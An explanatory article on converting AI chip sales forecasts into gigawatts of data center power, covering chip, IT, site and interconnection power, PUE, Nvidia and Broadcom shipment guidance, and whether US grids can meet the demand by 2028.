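# Turning AI chip forecasts into gigawatts, and whether power grids can supply them by 2028

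## Units and terms behind a gigawatt estimate

AI systems run on accelerators, chips built to do the large amounts of arithmetic that neural networks require. Some are graphics processors (GPUs), such as Nvidia's, and others are custom chips (ASICs), such as Google's TPU. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers, buildings that supply them with power and cooling. Because manufacturers publish the maximum power of most chips, analysts can multiply to convert a forecast of chip sales into a forecast of electricity demand, which they use to judge whether power grids can supply AI. The research group Epoch AI, for example, estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, roughly New York State's peak demand.

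Two analysts can start from the same chip forecast and reach answers that differ by a factor of two or more, because "a gigawatt of data centers" can mean at least four different quantities. Supply figures are also ambiguous, since a gigawatt of solar panels provides much less power on a July evening than a gigawatt of gas turbines.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. The unit of power is the watt. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or a thousand megawatts (MW). Energy is power multiplied by time, so a heater that draws one kilowatt for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

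A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 GW running all year uses 8.76 TWh. Dividing an annual total in TWh by 8.76 gives the average power in GW. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Seattle uses about 9 TWh a year, an average of about 1 GW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need about as much. Large US power plants generated about 4,429 TWh in 2025, an average of 506 GW, according to *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency.

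Annual electricity use, in terawatt-hours, is the right measure for fuel or emissions, but a poor guide to whether a grid can meet demand at every moment. A customer that uses 8.76 TWh evenly through the year needs a very different grid from one that uses the same amount mostly on summer afternoons. Forecasts of data center demand come in both terawatt-hours and gigawatts, and converting between them requires an assumption about how steadily the data centers run.

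### Four meanings of a data center gigawatt

Suppose a company buys a million accelerators, each rated at one kilowatt. That is a reasonable round number, since modern accelerators run at around a kilowatt or above, according to *Thermal design power*, a glossary entry from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

A chip's rated power usually means its thermal design power (TDP), the most heat its designers expect it to give off continuously. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so TDP also serves as the chip's maximum sustained draw. The million chips have a combined TDP of 1 GW, which is the smallest of the four figures because it leaves out everything that surrounds the chips. Manufacturers generally calculate a server's rated power by adding up the TDP of every component inside.

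IT power is the maximum power draw of all the computing equipment: the accelerators, the ordinary processors and memory in the same servers, the storage, and the network switches that connect the servers. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet that holds 72 GPUs, Epoch AI estimates that the servers need 1.53 times the power of their GPUs, and that all the IT equipment needs 1.14 times the power of the servers. At those ratios, the million chips need about 1.74 GW of IT power. Developers often mean IT power when they state the size of a building, and SemiAnalysis uses the trade term "critical IT power".

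Site power is the maximum power the whole facility needs, including cooling and electrical losses. The usual link between IT power and site power is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy use divided by the energy use of its IT equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the energy went to IT equipment. Cooling accounts for most of the non-IT energy use, and its share varies widely. The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* puts cooling at about 7% of electricity use in efficient hyperscale data centers (the very large ones that cloud companies run) and over 30% in less efficient corporate ones.

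PUE is normally an average over a year, but cooling systems work hardest on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore distinguishes ordinary PUE from "peak PUE", the ratio of a site's maximum total capacity to its maximum IT capacity. Epoch's default peak PUE is 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else, whereas Google's data centers averaged an ordinary PUE of 1.09 in 2025. Using the annual figure to size a site's grid connection would give too low a result. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the million chips need 2.44 GW of site power. The site multiplier is the ratio of site power to the chips' summed rated power. It is 2.44 in this case and varies with the chip and the building. Epoch rounded it to 2.5 for the 30 GW estimate above, so the chips in that estimate had a summed rated power of about 12 GW.

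Surveys of real data centers also show the gap between IT power and site power. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track 96 large AI data centers, and counts 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of site power across them, either of which a headline could fairly use.

Interconnection capacity is the most power a site is entitled to draw from the grid. Developers ask for more than they expect to use, to leave a design margin and to cover redundant equipment. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) put average use at around 50% of interconnection capacity, but warn that the documentation is thin. They project that US data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, which is an average of 74 GW but corresponds to 148 GW of interconnection capacity. Knowledge Problem's *You Can't Just Plug in a Data Center* reports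 that the Texas grid operator found that data centers consumed less than half the capacity they had originally requested for study, and lowered its forecasting assumptions as a result.

A site running the million chips without its own generators needs a grid connection of at least 2.44 GW, the full site power. Epoch estimates that large AI sites draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, which here would be 1.5 to 2.0 GW. If that average were half of the connection, as in the Berkeley estimate, the connection would be 2.9 to 3.9 GW. The upper end is probably too high, because the 50% figure covers data centers of every kind and AI sites may use a larger share of their connections.

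The same purchase of chips can therefore be reported as 1 GW, 1.7 GW, 2.4 GW or more than 3 GW. Comparing the chips' total rated power with a power plant's capacity understates the need by more than half. Treating the total of connection requests as consumption may overstate consumption by a factor of two, and by more if some projects are never built.

Percentages need the same care because they can be shares of different totals. *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), a study by Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues at the consultancy E3, gives data centers a load factor of 80–90%. The data center developer CloudHQ paid for the study. Load factor is average load divided by the site's own peak load, while the Berkeley figure of 50% is average load divided by the site's entitlement, so both can be true of one building. A data center with a 100 MW connection, a peak load of 60 MW and an average load of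 51 MW has a load factor of 85% and uses 51% of its connection. "Utilization" can also refer to a server, where it means computing work as a share of the server's maximum, and a server at zero utilization still draws power. The data file for IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) has separate series for installed capacity, PUE, load factor and electricity consumption, so a reader can redo the conversion.

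### What a grid has to cover

Grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, so annual averages are of little use to them. Planners size the system for its peak load, the highest demand in a given period, and add a reserve in case a plant or line fails, as the R Street Institute (2018), a Washington think tank, explains. The usual standard in North America is a reserve large enough to limit shortages to one day in ten years. *Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Moura and Hegerle, 2026) lists this standard among the criteria of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's power system.

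Peak demand is well above average demand. According to EIA's *U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July* (2025), demand in the 48 contiguous states reached 759 GW on July 29, 2025, 50% above that year's average of 506 GW. Two regional grids set records in July 2026. Demand on PJM's grid, which runs from New Jersey to Illinois, reached an estimated 168.2 GW on July 2, breaking a 20-year-old record, as Micek (2026) reported for S&P Global. Demand on ERCOT's grid, which covers most of Texas, reached 91.1 GW on July 22, according to EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026).

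A data center that runs day and night adds to demand during peak hours as well as the rest of the year. For most of the year the grid has spare capacity, called headroom, and another gigawatt of load on an April night may need no new equipment. At the summer peak, the same gigawatt may need a new plant. PJM's preparations for its July record show how close demand can come to capacity. The operator had received approval to cut power to data centers and other large customers "as a last resort," according to *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* (DiGangi, 2026).

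Total plant capacity makes meeting new demand look easier than it is. EIA counted 1,281 GW of US capacity at the end of 2025, over 500 GW more than the record peak in demand. But that figure is the most the plants can produce under specified conditions. Firm capacity, the output operators can count on when demand peaks, is far smaller for some kinds of plant. EIA's figures imply that large US solar plants, with about 151 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, produced an average of about 34 GW over the year. That average isn't their firm capacity either, because firm capacity depends on output at the hour when demand peaks. PJM's record peak came between 5 and 6 p.m., when solar output is already well below its midday level.

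Plants that burn fuel can also fall short. *Capacity vs. Energy*, a primer from the grid operator ISO New England, describes how this happened in the winter of 2017–18. The region had more than 32,000 MW of capacity, about 50% more than its forecast winter peak of 21,197 MW. But a two-week cold snap forced some generators offline and cut the output of others, and New England came close to running short. The difference between capacity and energy matters more as the mix of new plants changes. NERC's chief executive testified in March that most of the new resources due over the next five years are batteries and solar (Robb, 2026).

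Supply has to meet demand in each place as well as at each moment. Once the transmission lines into a region are full, spare power plants elsewhere can't supply a data center there, so one region can run short even when the country has enough power in total. Single sites are now large enough to strain a local grid. The largest that Epoch tracks, an Amazon campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power.

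### The whole chain, and why 2028

To estimate gigawatts for 2028, an analyst starts with the number of accelerators that manufacturers will ship, adds earlier chips still in service and subtracts retired ones to get the installed base. Multiplying the installed base by rated power per chip and by the site multiplier gives maximum site power. The analyst then adjusts for actual use to get the power the sites draw, and compares it with the firm supply that can reach them at the peak hour. Smith and colleagues forecast energy use similarly, going from shipments to installed base to average power per server, but they model storage and networking equipment separately and finish with an annual total in TWh.

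Chips can usually be ordered and installed sooner than new power supply can be built and connected. Customers order accelerators six months to two years ahead, judging by the horizon Smith and colleagues give for the forecasts they use, and Epoch assumes that a chip goes into service about one quarter after its sale. A large data center takes around two years to build, though xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. The R Street Institute estimated in 2018 that large power plants and transmission lines take three years or more. New plants also need permission to connect to the grid, which can take four to five years, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

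In December 2026, the end of 2028 is about 25 months away. Chips ordered next autumn could still be running by then, but a power plant that joined a four-year queue today would arrive around the end of 2030. Most of the large plants and power lines that can serve a data center in 2028 are therefore already on order or under construction. The remaining options are mainly quicker ones, such as generators at the data center or customers who agree to use less power at the peak. PJM buys capacity ahead of time by auction, and its auction for 2028/2029 ended 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

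## Forecasting how many AI chips will ship through 2028

Nobody outside the manufacturers knows exactly how many AI chips ship each year. Nvidia reports its sales in dollars. Google, Amazon and Meta design custom chips for their own data centers and rarely disclose how many they install. Smith and colleagues note that the companies that make those chips usually report the revenue as one total for all customers. Analysts therefore have to estimate shipments, even for past years. Smith and colleagues lowered their estimate of US data center electricity use in 2024 partly because the reported figures for GPU shipments in 2023 and 2024 had come down.

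### Ways to count chips

One method is to project how much customers will spend on accelerators and divide by the average price. If sales reach $100 billion and the average chip costs $40,000, customers will buy 2.5 million chips. If the average price turns out to be $50,000, they will buy only 2 million, even though the revenue forecast was right. Average prices are hard to estimate because large buyers negotiate privately and the mix of products changes every quarter.

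A second method forecasts shipments from factory capacity. An accelerator contains one or more dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed the dies with data. Advanced packaging joins them into one unit. The forecaster estimates how many accelerators the available dies, packaging and memory could each support, and takes the lowest number. If manufacturers could make enough dies for 12 million accelerators, package 10 million and get memory for 9 million, the forecast is 9 million. This is an upper limit, so the method works best when customers buy everything the factories make.

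The remaining method adds up orders and the forecasts companies give investors, known as guidance. Signed orders are good evidence for the near term, but they extend at most about two years ahead, and they overlap. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 GW of Nvidia equipment. It also described a campus at Portsmouth, Ohio, where an initial 4.25 GW will serve OpenAI. The campus is probably part of the 12 GW, so adding the two would count it twice.

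IDC and Omdia, the market research firms whose data Smith and colleagues use, combine all three methods. Analysts in this market collect server makers' reports on current and planned production, data on the supply and spending of foundries (the contract manufacturers that make the dies), and component suppliers' memory output. They then check their assumptions with industry experts. They also forecast total revenue and convert it into units with a model of prices and product mix, so a wrong price can distort the unit count even when the production data is good.

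### Why the counts keep changing

In the IDC data that Smith and colleagues use, accelerator shipments were just over 7 million in 2024, 73% of them GPUs and the rest custom chips. IDC forecasts 19 million for 2030. Steady growth between those years would be about 18% a year, with a little under 14 million chips shipped in 2028. The GPU figures cover only the US, but the custom chip figures cover the whole world because IDC has no separate US figure for them. Some of those custom chips are certainly outside the US, since Google sells computing time on its TPUs from Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

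Berkeley Lab has obtained four editions of IDC's forecast since fall 2023, so its researchers could see how it changed. The newer editions cut expected 2030 shipments by as much as half, but IDC raised its revenue forecast substantially between the mid-2025 and December 2025 editions. Smith and colleagues interpret this as a market shift toward fewer, more expensive and more powerful chips.

Halving a forecast of chip shipments may not change the power estimate. If each new chip contains twice the silicon and draws twice the power, half as many chips need the same electricity. Multiplying the new, lower unit count by an old figure for power per chip would then underestimate demand.

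IDC forecasts future high-end GPUs in B300-equivalents instead of forecasting individual products. The B300 is a recent Nvidia GPU of the Blackwell generation, and a future chip with twice its die area counts as two. IDC reasons that the supply of dies currently limits the market, so total silicon is easier to predict than how Nvidia will divide it among products. Power also rises with die size, so a count of B300-equivalents converts fairly directly into watts.

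The conversion is accurate only if a given area of silicon keeps drawing about the same power. Smith and colleagues hold the rated power of advanced GPU servers almost flat after 2026, with a small increase for memory, even though Nvidia has published specifications for its newer Rubin chips. If new chips draw more power per square millimeter, the method will understate power demand, and the error won't be visible in the unit forecast. The change of unit also makes editions harder to compare. Smith and colleagues attribute some, but not all, of IDC's downward revisions to it.

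Nvidia has changed what it calls a GPU. In its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia described the coming Rubin platform as using "NVLink 144", named after the connection that lets the GPUs in a cabinet work together. The cabinet it reported shipping this November is called the Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia was counting dies in the first name and packages, which hold two dies each, in the second. Server counts are also ambiguous. Smith and colleagues treat an NVL72 cabinet as 18 servers with four GPUs each, whereas a buyer might think of it as one machine.

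Smith and colleagues cover the uncertainty with two scenarios. Having 15% fewer accelerators lowers their 2030 electricity estimate by 11%, and having 15% more custom chips raises it by 2%. The second scenario is closer to Omdia's forecast, which has many more custom chips than IDC's but may include chips unrelated to AI. A 15% margin looks small for a forecast whose unit count has already been cut by up to half. The margin is more defensible if most of that cut came from packing more silicon into each chip, but the published data don't show how much did.

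### What the manufacturers expect to sell

Vendor guidance is newer than the IDC data, which date from late 2025, and it implies much faster growth. Nvidia's fiscal 2028 runs from about February 2027 to January 2028, so it nearly matches calendar 2027. In August, Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for that year, its first guidance a full year ahead. Customers' forecasts implied a doubling, but the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, described 70% as what supply would allow. Nvidia raised the figure to about 75% in November, according to Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026). Kress reaffirmed it on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). Forecast revenue rose by more than the five added points imply, because the fiscal 2027 base is also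 higher. The outlook excludes sales of data center computing chips to China.

On September 17, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Scotland that he expected to sell twice as many chips in the coming year. Constantin (2026) relayed the remark from Bloomberg in *Nvidia's Huang expects to sell twice as many chips next year* and pointed out that units and revenue are different measures. Huang's forecast is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's guidance of 75% revenue growth. Together they imply that average revenue per chip would fall by an eighth, yet Nvidia has already raised prices for fiscal 2028 and earns more from each new generation. Huang may have been counting Nvidia's ordinary processors as well as its GPUs, and the company expects revenue from those processors to more than double. He may also have meant demand, as in August. For a power estimate, the 75% guidance is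 the safer starting point because Nvidia tied it to supply it had already secured.

EconoTimes reports that Nvidia had $390 billion in supply commitments on October 25, which gives a rough measure of that supply. Growth of 75% would take fiscal 2028 revenue to about $740 billion. At the 72–73% gross margin that Nvidia forecast in August, those products would cost around $200 billion to make, so the commitments would cover nearly two years of production at that rate. Kerravala reports that supply agreements extend through the end of the decade, but Kress said in August that the largest parts of the commitments fall in the first three years.

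Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is taking 2 million more Nvidia GPUs between this autumn and about July 2028. Neoclouds, smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI computing, expect to end 2026 with 8 GW of installed capacity, up from about 3 GW a year earlier. Nvidia expects roughly a quarter of next year's business to come from AI labs that it is helping through investments and credit support. Those orders would be the most at risk if lenders became more cautious.

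Custom chips will add to these shipments. Broadcom, which develops them with Google and other customers, expects to supply roughly 10 GW in 2027. Its forecast is already in gigawatts, so analysts do not have to convert it from dollars, but it is unclear what the gigawatts measure.

### A worked example from dollars to gigawatts

Nvidia also gives investors a rate for converting between gigawatts and revenue. In August Kress put the company's revenue opportunity per gigawatt at about $18 billion for the Hopper generation, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, which is now replacing Blackwell. The rate rises because each chip costs more and because Nvidia now sells more of the surrounding equipment, including processors and several kinds of networking.

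Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, the three months to October 25. The company had expected Vera Rubin to supply about 20% of it, or $21.5 billion, which is 0.5 GW at $40 billion per gigawatt. The other $86.1 billion is 3.4 GW at the Blackwell rate, so Nvidia shipped equipment for about 4 GW in the quarter. If all of it had been Vera Rubin, the same revenue would have meant only 2.7 GW.

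The same steps give a figure for the full year. Nvidia's data center revenue was $89 billion in the second quarter, up 18% on the first, which implies about $75 billion for the first. The company forecast total revenue of about $130 billion for the fourth quarter, as Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reported, and at the latest 93% share about $121 billion of that would come from data centers. Fiscal 2027 data center revenue then comes to roughly $393 billion, or about 15 GW. If it grows 75%, in line with the company as a whole, fiscal 2028 brings in about $687 billion. The number of gigawatts depends on how quickly customers switch to Vera Rubin:

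| Vera Rubin's share of fiscal 2028 data center revenue | Equipment shipped |
|---|---|
| 50% | 22 GW |
| 75% | 20 GW |
| 100% | 17 GW |

Revenue growth of 75% thus corresponds to growth of roughly 15–50% in gigawatts. Applying the revenue growth rate directly to the 15 GW would give 26 GW, which is too high in every row of the table.

The conversion from revenue to gigawatts has errors in both directions. Kress's figures are what Nvidia could earn per gigawatt from a customer that buys its whole range. Customers who buy their networking elsewhere spend less with Nvidia per gigawatt, so the same revenue represents more gigawatts. Memory costs are pushing prices up, which means the same revenue represents fewer gigawatts. The conversion rate will have changed again by 2028, because Nvidia plans to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and its next generation, Feynman, in 2028.

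### Which gigawatt the vendor means

Nvidia did not say in August what its gigawatt figures include. It did say that each generation of equipment at the Portsmouth campus could amount to about 1.5 million GPUs for 4.25 GW, or 2.8 kW per GPU. That is too much for the chip alone, so the figures almost certainly include the rest of the server and the networking, and may also include cooling and electrical losses. In the same call, Huang put the total cost of a "gigawatt of data center" at about $60 billion. That phrase sounds like a whole facility, but the gigawatt could still refer only to IT power.

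If Nvidia means site power, the 17–22 GW in the table needs no further adjustment. If it means IT power, cooling and losses must be added, which raises the range to roughly 20–31 GW at the peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 that Epoch AI uses. The site multiplier of about 2.5 doesn't apply in either case, because it starts from the chips' rated power. Using it on a vendor's gigawatts would count the servers, and perhaps the cooling, twice.

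Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, puts the cost of a Vera Rubin data center at $47 billion per gigawatt, according to *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* (Mujtaba, 2026). Huang's figure of $60 billion is 1.28 times as high, about the gap that would appear if he meant IT power and Foxconn meant site power. This is only a hint, because the two figures may include different things.

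Customers appear to have the budgets for the gigawatts in the table. Nvidia expects the five largest hyperscalers to spend $1.3 trillion on capital expenditures in 2027. At $60 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 22 GW. Hyperscalers account for about half of Nvidia's data center business, so their share of its 2027 output would be 9–11 GW. Broadcom's 10 GW would bring the total to 19–21 GW if hyperscalers bought all of it. The $1.3 trillion would just cover that, but it also has to pay for ordinary cloud servers and for buildings that will open later.

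### How much the factories can make

*The Binding Constraint* (2026), published in June by the energy data company Enverus, forecasts that AI chip production will grow from about 1.2 GW in 2023 to 25 GW in 2030, with a range of 18–35 GW. Enverus bases its forecast on the capacity of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. AI chips took 20–25% of the world's EUV layer passes (exposures of one layer on a wafer) in 2025, and Enverus expects about 30% in 2030. Because other products have already claimed most of the existing capacity, it expects AI chip production to grow mainly through newly installed machines.

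Nvidia's 17–22 GW and Broadcom's 10 GW add up to 27–32 GW in 2027, more than Enverus's central figure of 25 GW for 2030, even without AMD and the custom chips that Broadcom doesn't make. Enverus is probably counting only the rated power of the chips, as its phrase "AI chip production" suggests. Dividing the vendors' total by 2.5 if they mean site power, or by about 1.7 if they mean IT power, gives 11–19 GW of chips. That is consistent with 25 GW in 2030, though production would already be well on its way there by 2027. If Enverus is counting chips alone, a single year's production of 25 GW would need over 60 GW of site power.

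Packaging and memory limit chip shipments through 2028 more than EUV machines do. Enverus names advanced packaging as the main near-term bottleneck. Nvidia emphasized memory more in August, when Kress described "extreme pricing conditions" that would get worse in 2027 and said the company was working with all three major suppliers to expand capacity. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least through the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028.

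If she is right, customers already want more chips than Nvidia can make, so factory output will determine how many ship in 2027, and more memory or packaging capacity would raise the number. The forecast for 2028 is much less certain because Nvidia has given no revenue guidance for the year that begins in February 2028. Chips that ship late in 2028 may also not be running by the end of the year, though installation has been getting faster. Kerravala reports that hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

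## How much power one chip needs once it is in a data center

Analysts who start from a number of chips, not from a vendor's gigawatts, convert it with one formula:

site power = number of chips × rated power per chip × site multiplier

The multiplier covers the power used by everything in the data center except the accelerators during the site's peak hour. Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses the same formula but splits the multiplier into a system overhead for the other computing equipment and PUE for the building.

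One million accelerators rated at 1,200 W each, like the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 cabinet, would need 1.2 GW by themselves. Epoch AI uses a multiplier of 2.5, which brings the total to 3 GW.

A chip's rating is a good guide to the most power it will draw. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports a mean peak of 696 W in stress tests of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs, rated at 700 W, on the Kestrel supercomputer. Product names can make it unclear how many GPUs to count. Strictly, a GB200 is a module with two GPUs and one ordinary processor, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

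### From the chip to the rack

The 1,200 W covers the GPU and its high-bandwidth memory. The cabinet, or rack, also holds ordinary processors with their own memory, network cards, fans, power supplies and the switches that let the 72 GPUs work as one machine. Based on Nvidia's specifications, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the whole rack at 132 kW, or 1,833 W per GPU. The other equipment therefore adds 633 W per GPU.

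Meta gives a more detailed breakdown for one of its data centers, which has 83,000 GB200 GPUs, in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026). Meta's racks differ from Nvidia's standard design. Each holds 36 GPUs, and each GPU has its own CPU instead of sharing one and gets twice the network bandwidth. Meta planned to limit each GPU to 960 W and calculated that the rack would then need 1,555 W per GPU. The other equipment would therefore add 595 W per GPU, close to the figure from Nvidia's specifications.

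The switches that link GPUs within the rack account for the largest part of that, at 261 W per GPU. The processors and their memory take 100 W. Power supplies, which convert the building's alternating current to direct current, lose 62 W per GPU, and voltage regulators lose a further 15% of what they pass to the smaller components. The fans need only about 8 W because liquid carries away most of the heat. Meta keeps the power draw of its network cards and optical modules confidential, but they probably account for most of the remainder.

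A rack's components rarely all reach their maximum power at the same moment. If they did, a Meta rack would need 72 kW. Allowing for typical use of each part lowers that to 56 kW, and a further cut of about a tenth, for peaks that don't coincide, gives the 49 kW that Meta set aside. Manufacturers' server ratings generally leave out such allowances, so estimates based on specification sheets tend to be high.

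### From the rack to the site

GPU racks need storage, management computers and switches to connect them. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* specifies 1.2 MW for a block of eight GB200 racks and this equipment. That is 2,083 W for each of the 576 GPUs, 250 W more than for the racks alone. Meta allows a similar amount for this equipment, with 154 W per GPU for its three layers of switches between racks and roughly 140 W for storage and general-purpose servers.

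The supporting equipment takes up a lot of floor space for the power it uses. *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (Yang, 2025), a slide deck by an Nvidia architect on the newer GB300 racks, lists a cluster of 9,216 GPUs with 128 GPU racks and 130 other racks. The other racks use about a tenth of the power.

The last addition is power for cooling and electrical losses in the building, which varies with the weather. Each main switchboard at Meta's site has about 3 MW, of which the planners assigned 2.7 MW to computing equipment and 0.3 MW to cooling, so the total is 1.11 times the computing power. On hot days in 2025, the cooling load briefly exceeded the plan. Climate matters even for liquid-cooled racks. Nvidia designs its newest systems to accept coolant at 45°C, which outdoor air can often cool without chillers. Nvidia says a site in Ireland may need extra cooling only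 in the hottest part of the year, whereas one in Arizona may need it for much of the year, and chillers on the hottest days. Summer heat also drives peak grid demand in much of the United States, so cooling load and grid demand can peak at the same time.

With a peak PUE of 1.2, which Epoch AI assumes for the big cloud companies, each GPU ends up needing about 2.5 kW:

| Part of the data center | Added per GPU | Running total | One million GPUs |
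|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and its memory | 1,200 W | 1,200 W | 1.2 GW |
| Rest of the rack, including conversion losses | 633 W | 1,833 W | 1.8 GW |
| Storage, switches and management outside the rack | 250 W | 2,083 W | 2.1 GW |
| Cooling and electrical losses at the hottest hour | 417 W | 2,500 W | 2.5 GW |

This method gives 2.5 GW for the million chips, half a gigawatt below the result from Epoch's multiplier. Most of the difference comes from the building's overhead. Epoch's multiplier assumes a peak PUE of 1.4, which would add 0.42 GW. Epoch also rounded the multiplier up from 2.44 to 2.5, which adds 0.07 GW. The two methods agree on the computing equipment to within 1% because both rely on Nvidia's GB200 specifications. The 2.5 GW figure suits the big cloud companies, and 2.9 to 3 GW suits operators with less efficient cooling. The PUE of about 1.14 that Smith and colleagues calculate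 for AI facilities would give 2.4 GW, but it is an annual average rather than a peak.

Meta's site provides a partly independent check. Its five buildings have 60 main switchboards of 3 MW each, or 180 MW for computing and cooling together. Ardestani and colleagues calculated that 74,000 GPUs would fit if each ran at its full 1,200 W. That is 2.4 kW per GPU, or 2.4 GW for a million GPUs, excluding any losses between the grid connection and the switchboards.

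### Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW

The multiplier of 2.5 became widely known through an Epoch AI estimate, which Epoch's *AI energy use* dates to January 2026. Epoch multiplied its quarterly sales counts for each type of chip, from early 2022 to the end of 2025, by the chip's rated power, then multiplied the total by 2.5. The result was about 30 GW, compared with the Netherlands' peak demand of 19 GW.

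A week earlier, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* had reported from the same sales data that the hardware needed "over 10 gigawatts". Both numbers are right, because the lower one is the rated power of the chips alone and the higher one is for the data centers around them.

Epoch lists several caveats:

- Rated power is a maximum, so 30 GW is what the chips would need if they all ran at full power at once. Average draw is lower.
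- The multiplier comes from a data center with GB200 NVL72 servers, and other facilities will differ.
- The data covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch leaves out smaller makers such as Groq, Cerebras and Intel, and doesn't think they would change the result much.
- For the last quarter of 2025, Epoch extrapolated the sales of Nvidia, Google and AMD from their average growth since early 2024.
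- Records for 2022 and early 2023 are incomplete and omit chips sold before then. This affects the early totals but hardly changes the one for 2025.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* data page counts chips delivered, some of which may not be running yet, and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. Most of its estimates have a range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

The multiplier is probably somewhat high for this purpose, because the big cloud companies own a large share of the chips and have more efficient buildings. With a peak PUE of 1.2 at every site, the same 12 GW of chips would need about 25 GW, and *AI Chip Sales* describes site power as "roughly twice" the chips' rated power. Another weakness is that Epoch applies a ratio from one Nvidia system to Google's, Amazon's and Huawei's chips. The evidence fairly supports a range of 25 to 30 GW. Other analysts have used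 lower multipliers, including the one implied by the consultancy London Economics' work on 2028 demand.

Satellite data can't settle the question, because Epoch AI calculates site power for most of the 96 sites it tracks by multiplying IT power by an assumed PUE (the ratio of site power to IT power). The sites' overall ratio of 1.3 is between 1.2 and 1.4, but it mainly reflects that assumption.

### How the rating changes by 2028

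For years, a GPU's power rating mattered little in forecasts. In an older analysis of the power used to train leading models, Epoch AI found that power per GPU was growing by only a few percent a year and that most of the increase came from using more GPUs. Power per GPU has grown faster in recent generations. A server with Nvidia's A100 GPUs needed 812.5 W per GPU, while a Vera Rubin rack, now in full production, needs nearly four times as much per GPU.

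Nvidia lists the rack's thermal design power as 227 kW at its highest setting, or 3.15 kW for each of its 72 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* reports that Nvidia raised the GPU's own rating from 1.8 kW to 2.3 kW during development to compete with AMD.

The table below applies the same method to four generations, with Epoch's allowance of 14% for equipment outside the rack and a peak PUE of 1.2:

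| Generation | Rated power per GPU | Server or rack power per GPU | Site power per GPU | Site multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 1,275 W | 1.7 kW | 2.5 |
| GB200 | 1,200 W | 1,833 W | 2.5 kW | 2.1 |
| GB300 | 1,400 W | 1,944 W | 2.7 kW | 1.9 |
| Vera Rubin | 2,300 W | 3,153 W | 4.3 kW | 1.9 |

Other companies' figures support the last two rows. Lenovo lists 136 kW of heat for its GB300 rack, slightly below the 140 kW that the table implies. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a 5 MW design with 1,152 Vera Rubin GPUs, or 4.3 kW per GPU. Supermicro doesn't state whether the 5 MW includes cooling, but its design extends to the cooling towers, and the racks alone would need only 3.6 MW.

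The multiplier falls because GPU power has grown faster than the power used by the equipment around the GPUs. Multiplying Vera Rubin's rating by 2.5 gives 5.75 kW per GPU, a third too much for a building with a peak PUE of 1.2. Using the GB200's 2.5 kW per GPU is a larger error in the other direction, because it gives 2.5 GW for a million Vera Rubin GPUs, which need 4.3 GW.

The higher rating is also a problem for forecasts in B300-equivalents, which assume that power rises in proportion to die size. Rubin and the B300, the GPU in the GB300 rack, each have two large dies, but Rubin's reported rating is 64% higher. If Nvidia's customers run Rubin at that rating, a forecast that counts each Rubin as one B300 will understate its power by about 40%.

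Power needs for the next generation, Rubin Ultra, are less certain. Walton's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* describes a 2027 rack with 576 GPUs, counting each die as a GPU. Its estimate of around 600 kW assumes that power per GPU stays at the Blackwell level. Vera Rubin racks now need about 1.6 kW per die, and at that rate the 2027 rack would need about 900 kW. Nvidia may have changed the design since the article was written.

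### Running chips below their rating

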